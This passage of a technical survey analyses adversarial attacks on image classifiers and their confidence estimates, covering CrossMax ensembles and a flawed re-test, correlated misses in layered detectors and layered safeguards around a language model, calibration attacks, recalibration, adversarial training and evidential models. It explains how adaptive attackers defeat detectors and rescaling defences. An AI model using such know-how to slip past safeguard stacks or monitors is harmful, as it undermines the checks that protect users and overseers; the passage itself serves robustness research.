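The average is 3 for cat and 18.7 for dog, so a plain ensemble predicts "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each network's highest logit from all its logits, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−50, 0). Next it subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. It then takes the median for each class, 0 for cat and −1 for dog, and predicts "cat". When combining layers of a single network, which differ in quality, CrossMax uses the third-highest value instead of the median.

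Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with a budget of 8/255, and reported the following robust accuracy:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several noisy resolutions only | 41% | 25% |
| Resolutions and intermediate layers | 53% | 46% |
| Three such self-ensembles combined | 72% | 48% |
| The same three, with light adversarial training | 78% | 51% |
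| Best earlier defence on the same benchmark | 74% | 43% |

The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so a figure of 72% has a margin of error of about eight points. Even so, matching the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training would have been a remarkable result. Attacks on the defence also changed images in ways people could recognise, such as redrawing a pear as two apples, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as further evidence of robustness.

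### The re-test and its own error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. The random shifts are large for images only 32 pixels wide, so a change that works for one shift may be in the wrong place for the next. A single gradient is therefore unreliable for guiding an attack.

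CrossMax obstructs attacks in a different way. In the example above, the dog score comes entirely from Network 2, so the gradient gives no information about how to fool Network 1. In the full defence, each class's score comes from one layer out of dozens, and another layer takes over as soon as the attack changes the order of the layers' scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. They concluded from their checks that gradient masking was very unlikely, though one of their own experiments could have raised suspicion. With ten separate networks and a budget of 4/255, CrossMax kept 22% accuracy, but it kept 0% when they did its two subtractions in the reverse order.

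Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues used standard adaptive techniques to cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at the same budget of 8/255.

Those are the corrected figures, from February 2025. The first version of the re-test, published in November 2024, had reported robustness close to zero, partly because of a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its change to 8/255 but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the total change grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 16/255, 24/255 and 31/255 in the next three. One finished image had changed by 83/255, about ten times the 8/255 limit, and the code allowed up to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr, two of the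 re-testers, promptly acknowledged the mistake.

Subtracting the original image from the final one and checking the largest difference would have easily caught the bug. Tramèr and Carlini, who co-authored the re-test, are among the field's most experienced at breaking defences, so a claim that a defence is broken deserves as much scrutiny as a claim that it works. An attack that exceeds its budget can make a sound defence look worthless, and one that is too weak can miss aDefence's flaws.

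Some robustness remained after the correction. On CIFAR-100, 14% accuracy is well above the 1% expected from guessing and the near-zero accuracy of ordinary networks at this budget, but it is only a third of what the best earlier defence kept. On CIFAR-10, 11% is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Fort points out that the first re-test attacked a simple demonstration version, and reports a preliminary figure above 20% for a stronger version on CIFAR-100. All of these figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

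Fort also argues that some successful attacks on the stronger version shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the model for two altered images, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, but it rests on two very low-resolution images, shown with a short list of possible answers.

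### When misses coincide

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and the system rejects anything that either one flags. The system misses 4% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) if the detectors' misses are independent, but still misses 20% if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the detectors miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

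p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, the fraction that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the 4% expected if the misses were independent. The joint rate can also fall below 4% if each detector tends to catch what the other misses.

Even two detectors that fail independently offer limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each new attempt has a separate 4% chance of passing both, 25 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one does. An adaptive attacker does better by searching for inputs that both detectors miss, so a correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks may be a poor predictor of how the combined system performs.

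Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this gap for safeguards placed in layers around a language model. They first attacked six layers one at a time and counted the cases in which every layer failed. From this count, they predicted that 47% of attacks would get through the full stack. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% got through, compared with 65% for the best layer alone. Stacking the layers therefore reduced the attack success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the predicted 18. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

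Part of the explanation is that four of the seven layers in the full study changed almost nothing on attacked inputs, so they could not make up for another layer's misses. Some targets were also easier to attack than others, whatever the defence. The results of two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers had a clearly higher correlation. The study therefore shows dependence between the layers but does not establish that similarities in how they work cause it.

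Shared training may also give the parts of a combined defence the same weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many distinct attacked inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. Fooling varied groups of digit classifiers took more inputs than fooling groups of similar ones. They then trained 20 varied classifiers further on labels from a single teacher network. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the group dropped substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. Testing each part of a combined defence alone would miss such a change.

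Adding more parts doesn't necessarily help either. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied ensembles whose members each see a differently transformed image. With reversible transformations such as flips and rotations, PGD attacks transferred from one member to another about 60% of the time, and an attack on a single member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. Irreversible transformations such as compression left accuracy at around 50%, and increasing the number of members made little difference. Liao and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to the transformations. But they attacked the irreversible versions only with transferred images, so an attack that used smooth replacements for those transformations might have removed some of the gain.

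### When combination pays

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack fools each voter independently, its chance of fooling the majority falls exponentially with the number of voters. With a 20% chance of fooling each voter, the attack beats a five-member vote 5.8% of the time and an eleven-member vote 1.2% of the time. Voting helps only if the members are already fairly robust. If the chance of fooling each voter is 60%, the attack beats a five-member vote 68% of the time, so voting makes matters worse. Strong adaptive attacks fool undefended networks far more than 60% of the time.

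This may be why combining members that are already robust has worked better. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble of adversarially trained networks kept about 49% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers could devise, compared with 43.9% for its best member alone. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) also found gains from majority voting, provided the members' losses responded differently enough to changes in the input. Robustness and diversity can conflict, though. *LOTOS* (2024) reports that smoothing each network, so that its output changes less with its input, made the individual networks more robust but also let attacks transfer more easily between them.

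*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) combines two weak detectors that strengthened each other under an adaptive attack. One reconstructs a network's intermediate layers from its last one and checks for unusual errors. The other applies mild learned transformations to the image and checks whether the prediction changes more than the internal features would suggest. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the pair had a robust accuracy of 33.7%, against about 17% when the researchers removed either detector. The combined system still failed on about two-thirds of the attacked images.

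Yun and colleagues' method of combining the scores may also help against overconfidence attacks. They convert each score to a standard scale based on clean images, on which a typical image gets 0, then square the two values and add them. An image that scores 3 and 0 gets 9, as does one that scores −3 and 0. The combined score therefore flags images that look too normal as well as those that look suspicious. The attacks on feature squeezing and on the consistency score both produced images that looked steadier than clean ones, which a detector that checks only one direction would accept.

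Every extra detector also brings false alarms. If two detectors each reject 5% of clean inputs, together they reject 5% when their errors coincide and 9.75% when their errors are independent, so the independence that helps against attacks also increases false alarms. Interactions between layers can add more. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one layer, but the assembled stack refused 83% because some layers altered what others received.

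An attacker who wants a bad input accepted must evade every detector, but an underconfidence attacker can get a good input rejected by triggering just one. Each added detector therefore gives the underconfidence attacker another target. In their tests, He and colleagues searched only for images that evade detection, so the tests could not have revealed this problem.

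## Recalibration and other defences built for calibration attacks

Recalibration is the easiest way to defend a confidence estimate, because it adjusts the reported number and leaves the network unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues, whose attack on a two-model ensemble was described earlier, compared several recalibration methods with adversarial defences and with two methods of their own. One of their own methods, compression scaling, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack in five of six set-ups. But its low ECE is little evidence that its confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, and the published averages suggest that they don't.

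### Four calibration attacks

A calibration attack changes a model's confidence and keeps its predicted label. Let p be the confidence in the predicted class and K the number of classes. Obadinma and colleagues define four versions:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between p and the probability of the second most likely class.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does.
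- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input and pushes p towards it.

The black-box version builds on Square Attack and keeps a change only if the objective improves and the label stays the same.

The maximum miscalibration attack has a ceiling that follows from the definition of ECE. Let q be the model's accuracy. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − q of the total, and their accuracy is 0. Their confidence can reach 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 1. The right answers have an accuracy of 1. Their confidence can't fall below 1/K, because the K probabilities sum to 1 and the predicted class has the largest, so the gap is at most 1 − 1/K. Weighting each gap by its share gives

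ECE ≤ q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

For a model with 88.1% accuracy on 100 classes, the ceiling is 0.991. With only two classes it would be 0.56.

### What the attacks achieved

The main experiments attacked 500 test images per dataset, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel and at most 1,000 iterations. These are the black-box results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | ECE | Mean confidence | Median queries |
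|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 42.7 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 41.5 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 42.7 |

Accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout. A Vision Transformer (ViT) did no better, with an ECE of 0.616 after the maximum miscalibration attack. Larger networks generally took more queries to attack, but they were not clearly more robust.

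Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall between the measured ECE of 0.606 and the ceiling of 0.991 to the limited number of iterations. The attack's objective is probably also a cause. The gap between the two most likely classes is already zero when both have a probability of 0.5, and the attack stops once the gap is below 0.01. If every right answer ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.56, which is close to the measured value. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *The Confidence Trap* and propose a replacement objective.

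ECE is a poor measure of the overconfidence attack, which is the only reason the attack looks mild in the table. When every answer has a confidence of 1, the ECE equals the error rate, about 0.12 here. On the ViT, which was already underconfident, the attack improved the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043, but a selective classifier would still have accepted many more wrong answers.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. On images that started at about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the ResNet's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For the ViT, the averages were 20 and 884.

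The white-box version, based on PGD, reached an ECE of only 0.187 on the same ResNet. The researchers explain that the attack has to discard its most effective steps because they tend to flip the label. The white-box figures are therefore a poor estimate of the worst case.

### Detectors

Standard detectors of attacked images did worse on calibration attacks than on attacks that change the label. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on the ResNet. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how an input's neighbours are arranged inside the network, Mahalanobis distance measures how far its features are from those typical of a class, and SpectralDefense examines the image's spatial frequencies. Their AUROCs on CIFAR-100 were as follows:

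| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 0.716 |

None of these attacks tried to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attack would presumably do even better. The drop was not universal, though. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the detectors still had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.99 against the white-box maximum miscalibration attack.

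### The defences compared

All the defences faced the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. The first three columns of figures are for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the last is for the ViT on the same dataset:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack | ECE after attack, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.568 |
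| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.542 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.405 |
| DCA | 86.6% | 0.049 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| SAM | 88.2% | 0.033 | 0.609 | 0.607 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.519 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.537 |
| Compression scaling (CS) | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.137 |

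Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which the operator chooses to make the true labels of a held-out set most likely. With T = 2, the logits (3, 1, 0) become (1.5, 0.5, 0), and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The held-out set normally contains no attacked images, so T corrects the miscalibration on clean images rather than the miscalibration an attack causes. After a maximum miscalibration attack, confidence needs to rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones, and no single T can do both. The ResNet was overconfident on clean images, so its T was presumably above 1, which would have lowered confidence in the right answers even further. This may be why it ended with a slightly higher ECE than the undefended network. *LiST* (2026) argues more generally that recalibration after training can't make a model more robust because it leaves the model unchanged, and proposes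 a training method instead.

Multi-domain temperature scaling chooses a separate T for each image. Obadinma and colleagues fitted it on clean images and on images altered by underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, so in principle it could raise confidence in some answers and lower it in others. It failed largely because it couldn't distinguish the three kinds of image.

The spline method fits a smooth curve that converts the network's confidence into a better-calibrated value. Its results varied more than any other method's, from an ECE of 0.681 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 to 0.071 for the ViT on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Much of this variation may depend on whether the network was originally overconfident or underconfident. The ResNet was overconfident on clean CIFAR-100 images, so the curve lowered its confidence. The ViT was underconfident on Caltech-101, with a mean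 confidence of 0.825 and an accuracy of 96.1%, so the curve raised its confidence, which also offsets an underconfidence attack.

DCA and SAM change the training. DCA penalises any difference between mean confidence and accuracy within a batch, and SAM optimises for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. Neither made much difference after the attack.

AAA (adversarial attack on attackers) slightly alters the logits the model returns, so that an attacker who follows them searches in the wrong direction. This lowered the ECE to 0.225 with almost no loss of accuracy. But like gradient masking, AAA disrupts the search for harmful inputs without removing them. An attacker could avoid it by following the original network's gradients or by computing the changes on a substitute model, but the comparison included neither attack.

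Ordinary adversarial training reduced the ECE to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine points. CAAT trains only on images from the white-box under- and overconfidence attacks, with their labels unchanged. Galil and El-Yaniv had proposed a similar defence in 2021, training on ACE itself. CAAT kept more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training but gave less protection. The comparison isn't a clean test of training on confidence attacks, because CAAT trained on changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and ordinary adversarial training on changes of up to 0.1. The white-box attacks that supplied CAAT's training images were also fairly weak.

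Three networks from a public ranking of adversarially robust models had ECEs between 0.21 and 0.25 after being attacked, about the same as CS. However, they classified only 62% to 69% of clean images correctly, and their ECEs were already between 0.14 and 0.19 before the attack.

### Why compression scaling scores well

CS squeezes the whole range of confidence into its upper end. Obadinma and colleagues divide the range into 15 equal bins and use only the top three or four for the output. With three, the simplest version of the mapping is

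new confidence = 0.8 + 0.2 × old confidence,

so 0.40 becomes 0.88 and 0.99 becomes 0.998. For each input, CS then finds the temperature that produces the new confidence, which leaves the label unchanged.

The method assumes that most answers are right and that attacks do harm mainly by lowering confidence. It also assumes that overconfidence attacks are too inefficient to push many wrong answers to very high confidence, so that most wrong answers stay at the lower end of the confidence scale.

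The ResNet's results on CIFAR-100 contradict the last assumption. The overconfidence attack raised mean confidence to 0.996. About 12% of the answers were wrong, so even if every right answer had reached 1, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.96. The maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence in wrong answers in the same way, so its mean of 0.502 over all answers implies that the right ones averaged only about 0.44.

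These averages also account for the low score. CS raises average confidence from 0.44 to 0.888 on right answers and from 0.97 to 0.994 on wrong ones. If 88% of the answers are right, they contribute 0.88 × (1 − 0.888) = 0.099 to the ECE, and the wrong ones contribute 0.12 × 0.994 = 0.119. The total, 0.218, matches the measured value. Nearly all of the improvement comes from raising confidence in right answers, while the wrong answers remain about as overconfident as before.

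A system that always reported a confidence of 0.88 would score even better, with an ECE close to zero before and after any attack that preserved the labels. But like the imaginary Model A described earlier, it would be useless for selective prediction.

### What rescaling cannot repair

Suppose an attack leaves a right answer with confidence 0.40 and a wrong one with 0.99. CS changes these to 0.88 and 0.998, so the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot's proof implies that no rescaling that preserves order can change this. A function that reversed the order would fix this pair but ruin the ranking on clean inputs.

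Obadinma and colleagues suggest that users of CS can still filter out the answers with the lowest confidence. After a fully successful maximum miscalibration attack, this lowers accuracy, because every right answer has lower confidence than every wrong one. For example, if 880 of 1,000 answers are right, dropping the bottom 200 removes only right answers, and accuracy falls from 88% to 85% (680 of the remaining 800). They report ECE and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error for each defence, but no measure of ranking, so their comparison can't show this effect.

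Two later papers found the same limit without any attack on confidence. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. Temperature scaling cut one detector's ECE from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but the detector blocked as many harmless inputs as before. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), temperature scaling did not improve, and sometimes worsened, the choice of which pixels to refer for review.

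### An attacker who knows about the rescaling

Obadinma and colleagues do not report any attack optimised through CS. On the ResNet with CS, their attack took a median of 39 queries, close to the 41.5 for the undefended network. This suggests that the attack used the original confidence and that the researchers applied CS afterwards. CS always gives the top class at least 0.8, so an attack that used the rescaled output could never have brought the gap between the two most likely classes below 0.01.

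An adaptive attacker would barely need to change the attack. If the operator used to reject answers below 0.7, the equivalent threshold after CS is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. An input crosses one threshold exactly when it crosses the other, so the old attack works as well as before. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.7, the system accepts everything, and an overconfidence attacker doesn't need to alter the input.

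An attacker who sees only the rescaled confidence can undo the formula by subtracting 0.8 and dividing by 0.2. Raina, Tan and colleagues describe a similar countermeasure for language-processing models in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They found that deliberate or accidental miscalibration can mask gradients and make a model look robust, but that attackers can remove this effect by adjusting the temperature.

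CS does limit the ECE. With the formula above, no attack that preserves the labels can push confidence below about 0.8, so the ECE of a model with 88% accuracy on 100 classes can't exceed about 0.29. An attack with a better objective might therefore raise the ECE above the measured 0.218. The limit also depends on accuracy. If a model were right only 60% of the time, CS would give it an ECE of at least 0.2 even without an attack.

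Dang and colleagues propose an objective that pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for every class. They used it on graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts partly by their connections. The attacker could add or remove only the target's own connections. Their full attack also tries to avoid changes likely to flip the label, restores the label if it flips, and explores several sequences of changes at once. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, it raised the ECE of a model with temperature scaling to 0.135, compared with 0.074 for the older attack.

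One recalibration method, DCGC, held up much better, with an ECE on PubMed of 0.065 under the full attack and 0.062 under the older one. DCGC changes the weights of the graph's connections, so it affects the network's input as well as the confidence it reports. Dang and colleagues conclude that methods which use the graph's structure are more robust, but their results are mixed. On Cora, another network of papers, two other such methods, CaGCN and GATS, had ECEs of 0.108 and 0.125, both worse than the 0.089 of plain temperature scaling. Dang and colleagues measured robustness only by ECE and reported no attack designed specifically for DCGC.

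## Adversarial training and evidential models

Unlike recalibration, adversarial training changes the network itself. Researchers designed it to protect predicted labels, but it also seems to make confidence harder to manipulate, while lowering confidence on unattacked inputs. Evidential models output a measure of how much evidence supports a prediction. Attacks on that measure succeeded easily in 2020, and a 2026 method that combines evidential models with adversarial training has so far been tested only against attacks on the label.

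### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the network f, y is the right label and L is the classification loss. For each batch of training images, the inner step uses PGD to look for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

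The formula contains only the label, but there is reason to expect some benefit for confidence. A two-class network is most uncertain at the boundary between the classes, where both have a probability of 0.5. If no change within the budget can push an image across the boundary, an underconfidence attack can't reach that point of maximum uncertainty.

An input that an attacker can't push across the decision boundary can still come very close to it. With two classes, a top probability of 0.51 keeps the label but gives an entropy of 0.6929 nats, against a maximum of 0.6931. With ten classes, the attacker can raise entropy without approaching the boundary. A prediction of 0.2 for the top class and 0.089 for each of the others keeps its label with an entropy of 2.26 nats, far above the 0.69 of an even split between two classes. Overconfidence attacks move inputs away from the boundary, so resistance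 to label changes does little to stop them.

Ledda and colleagues give a more formal argument in their 2024 paper. Suppose that a share z of the inputs that look like x belong to class A. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives A the probability z, which is perfectly calibrated. Now let an attacker lower the probability of whichever class is right by β. If the network gives A the probability α, its average loss under attack is

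−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which lies closer to 0.5 than z does. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes the network underconfident. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack must reduce the entropy by more, because it starts from a higher value.

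That conclusion needs another assumption, because an attacker who can shift probabilities by 0.2 can also raise 0.74 to 0.94, which is above the calibrated 0.9. The proof takes β as given, so only experiments can show how much adversarial training reduces it. The argument also covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, as Ledda and colleagues acknowledge.

### The uncertainty span

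To measure robustness without choosing one attacker's goal, Ledda and colleagues define the uncertainty span of an input as the highest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget, minus the lowest. They estimate the upper end with an underconfidence attack, which pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. For the lower end, they use the stabilising attack from the group's 2023 study, which is an overconfidence attack. A stronger attack could only widen the measured span, so it is a lower limit on the true span.

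They measured the average span of 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Both attacks used 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images per dataset, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows six of the networks. The last three columns give accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive figure means the network is underconfident.

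| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, label attack | Mean span | Gap, no attack | Gap, overconfidence attack | Gap, underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
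| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Entropy can't exceed 2.30 with ten classes or 6.91 with ImageNet's thousand, so these entropy spans cover 15% to 40% of the possible range. One CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark that figure as unreliable because the network's design is known to mask gradients. Networks that resisted label attacks better tended to have narrower spans, but the relationship was weak. For example, the ResNet-18 had the narrowest reliable span despite having one of the lowest accuracies under attack.

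The underconfidence is substantial. On clean images, the RaWideResNet is right 93% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.66, and the ResNet-18 is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.47. A system that rejected every ResNet-18 prediction with confidence below 0.7 would therefore discard many correct answers even without an attack. This underconfidence also explains why most of the CIFAR-10 networks were still underconfident after overconfidence attacks.

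An operator could correct the underconfidence by dividing the logits by a temperature below 1, but that would widen the span. Suppose an attacker can move the gap between two logits anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. The entropy then ranges from 0.67 down to 0.54, a span of 0.13. If the operator multiplies the logits by three, the gap ranges from 1.2 to 3.6 and the span becomes 0.42. The attacker has gained nothing, and with two classes the system would still reject inputs in the same order. A narrow span can therefore partly result from low confidence, and a network that gave every class the same probability would have a span of zero.

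The ranking includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show how much of the span adversarial training removed. A test by Ledda and colleagues gives better evidence. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and ran an overconfidence attack on the 800. For five of six robust networks, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by entropy fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. In the group's 2023 tests, the same budget had completely broken ordinary ensembles. The sixth network, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, this network did best, with an AUROC of 0.91 under attack.

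All these results concern the entropy of single networks under one kind of gradient attack. Ledda and colleagues did not test variance across ensemble members or dropout passes, partly because adversarially trained Bayesian models are hard to find. The earlier results with ACE and CAAT were less favourable to adversarial training.

### What an evidential model reports

An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, while an evidential model outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists. The distribution resembles the spread of predictions from a large ensemble, but computing it takes only one pass through one network.

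Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax function with a layer that outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero but not negative. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and their sum is S.
- The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S.
- The uncertainty is K/S, where K is the number of classes. Later papers call this vacuity.

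Suppose a digit classifier has 40 units of evidence for "3" and none for the other nine digits. Then S is 50, the probability of "3" is 41/50 = 0.82, and the vacuity is 0.2. With no evidence, S is 10, every digit has a probability of 0.1, and the vacuity is 1.

Vacuity can separate ignorance from ambiguity. In a two-class problem, evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (99, 99) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), but vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. *probly* (2026) still uses vacuity to measure epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the predicted probabilities to measure total uncertainty.

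Training rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others. But the data don't specify how much evidence an image should receive, which has led to doubts about what the resulting values mean. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that evidential methods can work well in practice despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that the usual training produces relative uncertainties rather than absolute ones. Relative values can still rank inputs, but they are a weak basis for a fixed threshold.

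### Attacks on the evidence

Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2018 that their model withstood adversarial changes better than Bayesian networks did. Two years later, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four Dirichlet models and found none of them robust:

- EvNet is the evidential model of Sensoy and colleagues.
- PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, for which it learns to output a flat Dirichlet distribution.
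- DDNet learns to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

The main measure of uncertainty was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is low when the distribution concentrates around one set of class probabilities. Attacks aimed only at changing the predicted label often made this measure unreliable too. In one example, small changes to a correctly classified image of a frog led to a prediction of deer or bird, with about as much total evidence as before, or more. When Kopetzki and colleagues used differential entropy to detect attacked CIFAR-10 images, the strongest attacks reduced the area under the precision-recall curve to 31–43%. Random ranking would give 50% if half the images were attacked, so the models were generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

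Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the differential entropy directly. An underconfidence attack made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, and an overconfidence attack made photographs of house numbers look familiar. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for telling the two groups apart. The radius is the largest change allowed in the L2 norm. A radius of 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 4.6 brightness steps.

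| Model | No attack | Underconfidence, radius 0.2 | Underconfidence, radius 1.0 | Overconfidence, radius 0.2 | Overconfidence, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 47.2% | 17.6% | 40.7% | 21.8% |
| PriorNet | 54.4% | 30.0% | 15.6% | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| DDNet | 82.8% | 59.2% | 16.0% | 57.2% | 15.6% |
| EvNet | 80.3% | 45.4% | 17.9% | 46.5% | 28.0% |

At larger radii, several scores settled at 15.4%. If the test used the full standard sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house-number images, 15.4% is the score for a completely reversed ranking, in which every unfamiliar image is rated more certain than every familiar one. A random ranking would score 28%.

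PostNet's apparent robustness to large changes is doubtful. On a dataset of electric-motor measurements, its score under the overconfidence attack fell from 74.5% to 32.1% at a radius of 0.5, then rose to 99.4% at a radius of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density estimate helps against large changes. But a larger radius can't raise the true worst-case score, so the attack at radius 4 must have missed harmful changes that the attack at radius 0.5 found.

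Evidential models may also look robust because of gradient masking. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) proves that when the evidence for every class is zero, the gradient of the training loss is also zero, whatever the correct label is. A network trained on just four digits learned two of them and stayed at zero evidence on the others. The same effect could stop PGD, because an overconfidence attack that starts from an unfamiliar image with zero evidence may have no gradient to follow.

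### Certificates and robust training

Kopetzki and colleagues planned to use attacks in training, so they wanted a test that didn't depend on attacks. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Here the vote was on whether the input is familiar. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain L2 radius can alter the vote.

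They compared ordinary training with three alternatives, which added images with random noise, images from label attacks or images from attacks on differential entropy. Each cell below gives the percentage of familiar images, then of unfamiliar ones, that the smoothed model identified correctly with a guarantee, at the lowest of three noise levels:

| Model | Ordinary training | Random noise | Label attacks | Uncertainty attacks |
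|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 23.6 / 99.3 | 63.3 / 93.4 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 |
| PriorNet | 83.2 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 97.5 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 |
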